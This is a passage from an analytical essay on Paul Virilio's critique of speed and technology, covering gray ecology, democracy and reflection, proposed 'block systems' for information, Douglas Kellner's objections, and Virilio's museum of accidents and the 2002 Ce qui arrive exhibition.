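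Virilio calls the concern with this loss "gray ecology" and sets it beside the green ecology of air, water and wildlife. Speed pollutes distance and the experience of crossing it. A person who can see and speak to any place at any moment has less reason to go there, and he compares the able-bodied person surrounded by equipment at home with a disabled person who depends on it.

Part of this is a forecast, and it has held up poorly. Virilio told Dufresne that telecommunications reduce movement, but international tourist arrivals rose from roughly half a billion a year in the mid-1990s to almost 1.5 billion in 2019, as the Internet spread. Perhaps people travel more because they have seen so much of the world on screens, and a crowded planet may well feel smaller.

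The rest is a judgment about what people should value, which travel figures can't settle. Distance was also a burden: an emigrant in 1900 might never hear a parent's voice again, and would probably not have seen the telephone as pollution. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, whom Llorca Abad quotes, finds the complaint odd coming from Virilio, a Catholic. He says telecommunication is the essence of Catholicism and the popes, who bless the city and the world, were the first globalizers.

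Virilio, an urbanist, describes the shrunken world as a city. He sees a virtual city above the real ones, made of networks and with no location. Cities such as Singapore, Paris and Milan become its boroughs, and ordinary cities become its suburbs, as neglected as the housing estates around Paris. He expects poverty to divide cities from one another in every region instead of dividing continents. He also expects a split between people with secure jobs and homes and "nomads" who move from one precarious job to the next. The virtual city is among his more useful ideas, because researchers can check whether income and investment gather in well-connected cities at the expense of the others.

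Lyra doubts that the network covers as much as Virilio thinks. She found his viewpoint European, since the new technologies reached only a small part of the population in countries such as Brazil. That objection is weaker now, as more than two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024. Virilio also feared that humanity would be reduced to uniformity, and Lyra's reply that differences persist even as borders weaken has held up better. The CrowdStrike failure supports her view in a small way, because differences in the software people used limited how far it spread.

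Martinez objects to another kind of uniformity in the book, the prediction that multimedia will replace painting, drawing, writing and television. Virilio told Petit that television was "already dead" because interactivity would finish it. Martinez argues that media tend to accumulate, and that cinema survived television by adapting to it. Lyra added that television was still the main source of information for most people in Brazil. Virilio was partly right about broadcasting, since in May 2025 Americans spent more of their viewing time on streaming services than on broadcast and cable channels combined. But writing has not disappeared, and people now type messages they would once have spoken. Streaming has also made viewing less simultaneous, because each household can watch when it likes, whereas Virilio expected interactivity to impose a shared moment on everyone.

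### Reflex and reflection

Virilio argues that absolute speed leaves no room for democracy. He reminds Petit that nineteenth-century enthusiasts expected railways to bring peoples together in a world democracy, and he told Futoransky that the trains carried German troops to the First World War instead. He sees the same innocence in promises about the Internet.

As a contrast, Virilio points to Athens, where, he says, those who ran the ships had to run the city. Mallamaci explains that a warship needed many rowers, so the city had reason to share power with them, while a signal at the speed of light needs none. This argument about labour has some merit, because rulers find it harder to ignore people whose work they need. But the Persian king also had fleets full of rowers and gave them no vote, so needing rowers can't have been enough to produce a democracy.

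His more direct argument is that democracy needs time for reflection. "I believe in reflection, not reflex," he told Dufresne, adding that electronic democracy would resemble opinion polls and television ratings. He described democracy to Futoransky as a time of common reflection, and he feared a system in which everyone is connected to everyone and questions get immediate answers. By 2002 he was making the argument more strongly, saying in *Konflikte* (Virilio and de Kerckhove) that industrial society had standardized opinions and products and that the information revolution was synchronizing them. He thought this synchronization was a worse tyranny than anything Orwell had imagined.

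Virilio is right that people often answer differently when they have had time to think and to hear each other, and that a poll taken an hour after an event doesn't measure considered views. But that doesn't show that fast communication forces fast decisions. He told Dufresne that direct democracy might work in a Swiss canton but not on a worldwide scale. Yet Switzerland as a whole, with about nine million people, usually votes on national questions several times a year. The government announces the subjects months ahead, and voters who get their news instantly still have to wait for voting day. Similarly, during the five-second trading halt in Chicago in 2010, traders kept their fast connections but the exchange made them wait.

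## The critique of progress and the museum of accidents

Virilio wanted people to judge technology as critics judge art. He called himself an art critic of technologies to claim the right to admire some machines and reject others without being taken for an enemy of them all. In a later interview for the magazine Vice, Dumoucel's *Paul Virilio*, he said that art lovers are free to prefer one style to another, but love of progress has become an obligation. He denied ever wanting to go back to the past. By then he had no car, television, computer or mobile phone, though he had once driven a Jaguar at more than 200 kilometres per hour. In an October 1994 interview, Wilson's *Cyberwar, God And Television*, he said he loved watching the landscape from France's high-speed trains.

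Virilio opposed the "propaganda of progress", which promises endless acceleration and leaves out what people lose by it. He told Petit that "it is necessary to determine what is negative in what seems positive", a line the historian Zachary Loeb quotes in Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck*. According to Lyra, Virilio argued that people in the nineteenth century could be romantic about progress because they did not yet know its effects, but that nobody has had that excuse since the atomic bomb.

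This underrates what people knew. At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in September 1830, a locomotive ran over William Huskisson, a member of Parliament, who died that evening. Newspapers across Britain reported his death, and the country went on building railways. Many people knew about the losses and accepted them, though a critic can dispute that choice.

### Occupation and resistance

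Virilio quoted the film critic Serge Daney to explain why so few people criticised the new media. Nobody talked about the Resistance during the Occupation, he told Dufresne, and "the media are the Occupation". He expected multimedia to be far worse. He told Petit that most intellectuals had become "collaborators or even advertisers of the technological boom". "Collaborator" is a grave accusation in France, where it means someone who worked with the German occupiers. Courts sentenced some collaborators to death after the war.

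The comparison is partly right about silence, since a television channel has little reason to broadcast attacks on television. But the German army took France by force, whereas customers bought Windows 95 willingly. The word "collaborator" also prejudges the dispute, because a philosopher who thinks that networks do more good than harm may be mistaken but has not betrayed anyone. Newspapers and magazines also regularly printed interviews with Virilio, which the occupiers of 1940 did not do for their opponents.

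Virilio also mentioned a better precedent to Dufresne. He said the first computer scientists warned in 1947 and 1948 that their invention could be the best or the worst of things and might become a new totalitarian power. He named nobody, but the description fits the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1947 Wiener publicly refused to share his work with a missile researcher, and a year later he wrote in *Cybernetics* that the new science had great possibilities for good and for evil. Wiener understood the machines, kept working on the theory behind them, and said which use he objected to.

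Virilio is much vaguer about what resistance would involve. Dumoucel quoted his earlier remark that resistance means refusing to collaborate rather than opposing new technologies, and he stood by it. When she asked whether she should throw her laptop out of the window, he answered that this was a matter for political, economic and environmental development, not for individuals. So he wanted some kind of collective action, and the closest he came to describing it was a comparison with the railways.

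### "Block systems" for information

The railways had their block system, and Virilio told Dufresne that it was "our turn to invent the block systems of worldwide information", and to do so before any accidents happened.

He did not say what such a system would be. Engineers can design railway signals because the danger, two trains in the same place, is clearly defined. Messages don't collide in that way, and people disagree about which ones do harm, so his phrase could cover very different controls.

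Engineers had already built one control to protect the network from overload. In October 1986 the Internet became so congested that the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers kept resending lost data, which made the congestion worse. Van Jacobson, who worked at one of the sites, helped devise rules that make a computer send data more slowly when some of it goes missing, and by 1996 computers across the Internet were following these rules.

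Other controls slow the spread of messages without anyone judging their content. After false rumours on WhatsApp helped set off lynchings in India in 2018, the company limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and it reported a 70% fall in forwards of those messages.

Copying the railway literally would go much further. A train needs a signalman's permission to enter a section, so someone would have to decide which messages could pass, which would be censorship. Virilio's comparison does not rule this out, though he almost certainly did not want it, since he complained to Dufresne about military control of information.

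Jacobson and WhatsApp both acted after the trouble had started, so neither met Virilio's condition that the controls should come first. It is hard to put controls in place before anyone has seen the danger. Controls can also cause accidents themselves. *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018* (2018), an obituary in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, mentions his interest in the new accidents that happen while people are avoiding accidents. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was one of these, because a faulty update to a security product caused it.

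Virilio later grew sceptical of precautions. He told Dumoucel that he agreed with the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who called for a new ethics of responsibility now that humans can destroy humanity. But he rejected the precautionary principle, which says that authorities should act against a serious risk before they have proof of harm. He called it a mask that helps the propaganda of progress, and said that at the highest level of danger there are no "measures of caution" to take. But a block system is a measure of caution. If he still believed in the railway comparison, he needed to explain why it stops working for the largest dangers, and he didn't in that interview.

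### Kellner's objection

The American philosopher Douglas Kellner thinks that Virilio's studies of war are his best work but also the source of his main mistake. In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, Kellner argues that Virilio took a model that suits military technology and applied it to computers, which is why Virilio speaks of an "information bomb" with its own fallout. In Kellner's view, this makes Virilio's account one-sided and technophobic, and Virilio overlooks the democratic uses of new media.

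Kellner sees a struggle over technology, in which governments and corporations try to control the new media while individuals and social groups try to use them for their own purposes. He argues that Virilio leaves this struggle out, and so has no politics to offer and can only lament. He contrasts Virilio with the German critic Walter Benjamin, who looked for ways to turn the new technologies of his time to progressive ends.

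Kellner could have pointed to cases from before the interview with Petit. In 1994, supporters of the Zapatista rebels in southern Mexico spread the rebels' statements around the world by e-mail, so they did not have to rely on television networks friendly to the government. *The art of the accident* (Murray, 2008) describes a later example, in which the artist Beatriz da Costa fitted pigeons with small sensors to map air pollution. Her project used fast electronic links to serve the green ecology that Virilio said he wanted to supplement.

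Virilio answered this kind of criticism in several ways. He told Petit that he was not a prophet of doom, and that loving something means recognising its bad side as well as its good one. When Dufresne asked him for merits of the information society, he said that it raises the question of a common language and could lead people to see themselves as inhabitants of one Earth, but he then called both prospects fearsome. His main defence was that advertisers already praised the machines, so somebody had to describe their negative side.

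These answers rebut the charge of technophobia, since a technophobe would not ask engineers to invent better controls. Kellner also exaggerates when he writes that Virilio never speaks of putting technology to positive use. In 1986, Virilio had written approvingly about simulators that help people avoid accidents.

The defence that somebody must present the negative side of technology is weaker. A lawyer may argue one side of a case because the jury also hears the other side, but a person who reads only Virilio hears only one. The defence has also weakened since the interview. Kellner agrees that most talk about the new technologies was uncritical at the time and calls Virilio a useful antidote, but readers need that antidote less now that newspapers regularly report the harms of social media.

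None of this answers Kellner's complaint about politics. He wants to know who would use the technology differently and how they could win, and Virilio offers a call to resist. But Kellner was too hopeful. He expected a softer "Microsoft capitalism" of small, flexible and less lethal machines, though he warned of monopoly. A handful of companies now run services that billions of people depend on, which is closer to the single system of power Virilio described to Dufresne, though Virilio put it in the hands of the Pentagon.

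### A museum for failures

Virilio's most concrete proposal was a museum of accidents. He tells Petit that he has nothing against showing catastrophes because "a museum of accidents is necessary" (p. 47 of the English edition). He adds that the video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, in 1991 had already gone into a museum. Virilio had proposed the idea at least thirteen years before the interview. In a passage from *Pure War* that Kellner quotes, he says museums should give the accident a place, as they had given one to machines, and that visitors should study it as a product of technology rather than as a lesson in safety.

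Virilio set out his reasons in his 1986 essay *The Museum of Accidents*, which marked the opening of the science museum at La Villette in Paris. The location suited him because the state had spent heavily on a giant modern slaughterhouse there in the 1960s, closed it in 1974, and then turned an unfinished hall into the museum. He reminded readers that the place had been the scene of "a monumental error in programming".

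Virilio begins from the view, best known from the philosopher Karl Popper, that scientists make progress by refuting theories. A museum that hides errors therefore gives a false picture of science. He thinks hiding errors also makes the public trust scientists less, as it does with politicians.

This argument treats a broken machine as if it were a refuted theory. A bridge collapse disproves the engineers' belief that their design would hold, but not any law of physics. The American engineer Henry Petroski had made that point a year earlier in *To Engineer Is Human*, which treats each new structure as a hypothesis. With that correction, Virilio's conclusion holds. A museum that shows only successful rockets leaves out much of how people learned to build them.

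Virilio also relies on the double meaning of the French verb *exposer*, which means both to exhibit and to put at risk. As he explained to Wilson, a painter exposes his work, and a person who crosses the street without looking exposes himself to the cars. Virilio wanted to exhibit accidents so that fewer people would suffer them, and his model was the simulator. In a flight simulator, a pilot can lose an engine, make the wrong decision and come out unharmed. Virilio thought that simulators refuted Aristotle's remark that there is no science of accidents, but here again he mixes the two senses of "accident".

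A museum can work only partly like a simulator. Pilots learn because they have to act, and they can repeat the exercise until they get it right, while most museum visitors just look. A simulator also presents only the failures somebody thought to program, but Virilio wanted his museum to prepare people for what nobody expected.

Virilio did not want wreckage on display because he thought it would feed morbid curiosity and start a new romanticism of ruins. He compared it to a beggar exaggerating his sores to win pity. He preferred high-speed film and computer images, which can show a thing as it breaks apart. The novelist J. G. Ballard's experience supports his view. Ballard exhibited crashed cars in a London gallery in 1970, and by his own account drunken guests attacked them at the opening.

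Japan Airlines has nevertheless used wreckage to teach. One of its jumbo jets hit a mountain in August 1985, killing 520 people. Since 2006 the airline has shown staff and outside visitors parts of the aircraft, including the rear bulkhead, which burst in flight because Boeing's technicians had repaired it wrongly seven years earlier. The airline can explain how the faulty repair led to the crash, whereas Ballard gave his guests no explanation of the crashes.

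### Television as the museum

Virilio ends the 1986 essay by saying that the museum already exists as television. His example is a news report he watched on 18 February, in which a 180-metre block in a Paris suburb turned into 70,000 tons of rubble in eight seconds. The example is strange because a demolition crew brought the building down on purpose. He repeated the claim to Wilson in 1994 and added that television's only art is to be the site where all accidents happen.

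A museum may show the same pictures as television, but a curator can select them, slow them down and explain them. In the essay Virilio calls the Challenger explosion, which he says hundreds of millions of viewers saw live, the real exhibition of science and technology at the end of the century. The main American networks were not showing the launch live, and most people saw the explosion in replays. Repeated viewing taught them little about the cause. Investigators found an important clue in other footage, from cameras at the launch site, which showed a puff of smoke near the faulty joint less than a second after the booster ignited.

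By the time of the interview with Petit, Virilio was losing patience with television, which he called the advertising or propaganda medium par excellence. In a 2002 catalogue essay, he described it as a "museum of horrors". He argued that the Soviet media had censored accidents by hiding them, and that the Western media censored them to the same effect by repeating them until they blinded the viewer.

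The outcomes differed, because people near Chernobyl could not protect themselves from a danger nobody had told them about, while a viewer who has seen a crash forty times can still look up what caused it. But the argument gave Virilio's museum the clearer purpose of supplying the understanding that television left out.

### *Ce qui arrive*

Virilio got to try this in a temporary exhibition, *Ce qui arrive* ("what happens"), titled *Unknown Quantity* in English. It ran from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003 at the Fondation Cartier, a centre for contemporary art in Paris. In his foreword, Virilio called it a "prefiguration" of a future Museum of the Accident and promised a critical distance from the horrors on the news. The Fondation Cartier stated a more modest aim on its official page, presenting the show as the start of a discussion rather than a complete history of accidents.

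Sterken's *Ce qui arrive*, a review from the time, describes the exhibition's rooms. On the ground floor, the architect Lebbeus Woods bent 900 thin aluminium rods to trace how pieces of the building would fall if it collapsed. Nancy Rubins hung a mass of scrapped aircraft parts, and Stephen Vitiello amplified the hum of the ceiling lights.

Downstairs were films and television footage, including endless loops of the Amoco Cadiz oil spill, the explosion at a chemical factory in Toulouse, the collision of two airliners on Tenerife, and the Challenger disaster. Bruce Conner's film *Crossroads* showed a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll repeatedly, from 27 viewpoints. Several New York artists, including Wolfgang Staehle, contributed pictures of 11 September 2001. Staehle's webcam had transmitted a view of Manhattan every five seconds throughout that month. The centrepiece was a filmed conversation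 about Chernobyl between Virilio and Svetlana Alexievich, who had collected testimony from survivors.

Sterken was surprised that Virilio, who liked to moralise, had given in to the voyeur's wish for more of the same images. He compared the lower floor, with its sirens and weeping witnesses, to an amusement park. Joseph Nechvatal, an artist who had lived near the ruins of the World Trade Center, was angrier. His *Review of Paul Virilio's "Ce qui arrive"* called most of the show deeply irresponsible and objected to including the attack in a museum of accidents, since "it was no accident". He also complained that the exhibition showed smoking ruins and nothing about any individual.

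*Say Fear Is a Man's Best Friend*, an essay in Datacide, a magazine of radical politics and electronic music, points out a deeper problem, which is that an exhibition that groups disasters by their shock leaves out their causes. An earthquake, a bombing and a reactor failure can look alike in the moment of shock, but each has its own causes, which built up slowly. Leaving them out is a serious fault in a museum of accidents, because people need to know what caused one accident to prevent the next.

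Virilio saw part of the danger when he wrote in the foreword that the hijackers had set up "a fatal confusion between the attack and the accident". But he then added to the confusion by showing the attack among accidents, and he later told Dumoucel that the attack was an accident and not an event. The difference between an attack and an accident matters because investigators look for culprits after an attack and for a fault after an accident.

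After the towers fell, American investigators found that the impacts had knocked fireproofing off the steel, and the model building code later called for an extra staircase in very tall buildings. Virilio could have exhibited those findings without calling the attack an accident.

PopMatters' *Unknown Quantity by Paul Virilio*, a review of the catalogue, is more favourable. The reviewer argues that news pictures arrive too fast for anyone to understand them, and that an art book with more than 300 illustrations gives readers room to think. Sterken likewise absorbed the conversation with Alexievich only when he read it in the catalogue. The book may have been a better museum than the exhibition, because visitors can't stop a loop the way readers can stop at a page. Virilio also wanted a permanent museum in Paris, but Radio Ecoshock reports that it never came about.

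### Later uses

Other writers have applied the idea to new fields. Richer (2021), in *Paul Virilio, l'accident comme ressource immatérielle*, treats accidents as a resource for architects and town planners, who have long based their rules on fires and floods. Loeb's essay in Real Life starts from the six-hour outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in October 2021. He asks which future accidents people are overlooking in their excitement about AI, the metaverse and cryptocurrency, and he imagines an AI system that rejects someone's loan application. This is an odd example of an accident, since the system may be doing just what the bank wants, and Loeb himself notes that some of the most disturbing science fiction is about computers that work as intended. His better example is the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would misread the new century.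 He says many people now remember it as a joke because programmers fixed the fault in time. They dealt with the accident before it happened, as Virilio asked, but they knew what the fault was and when it would strike, and nobody knows this about most of the dangers Loeb lists.
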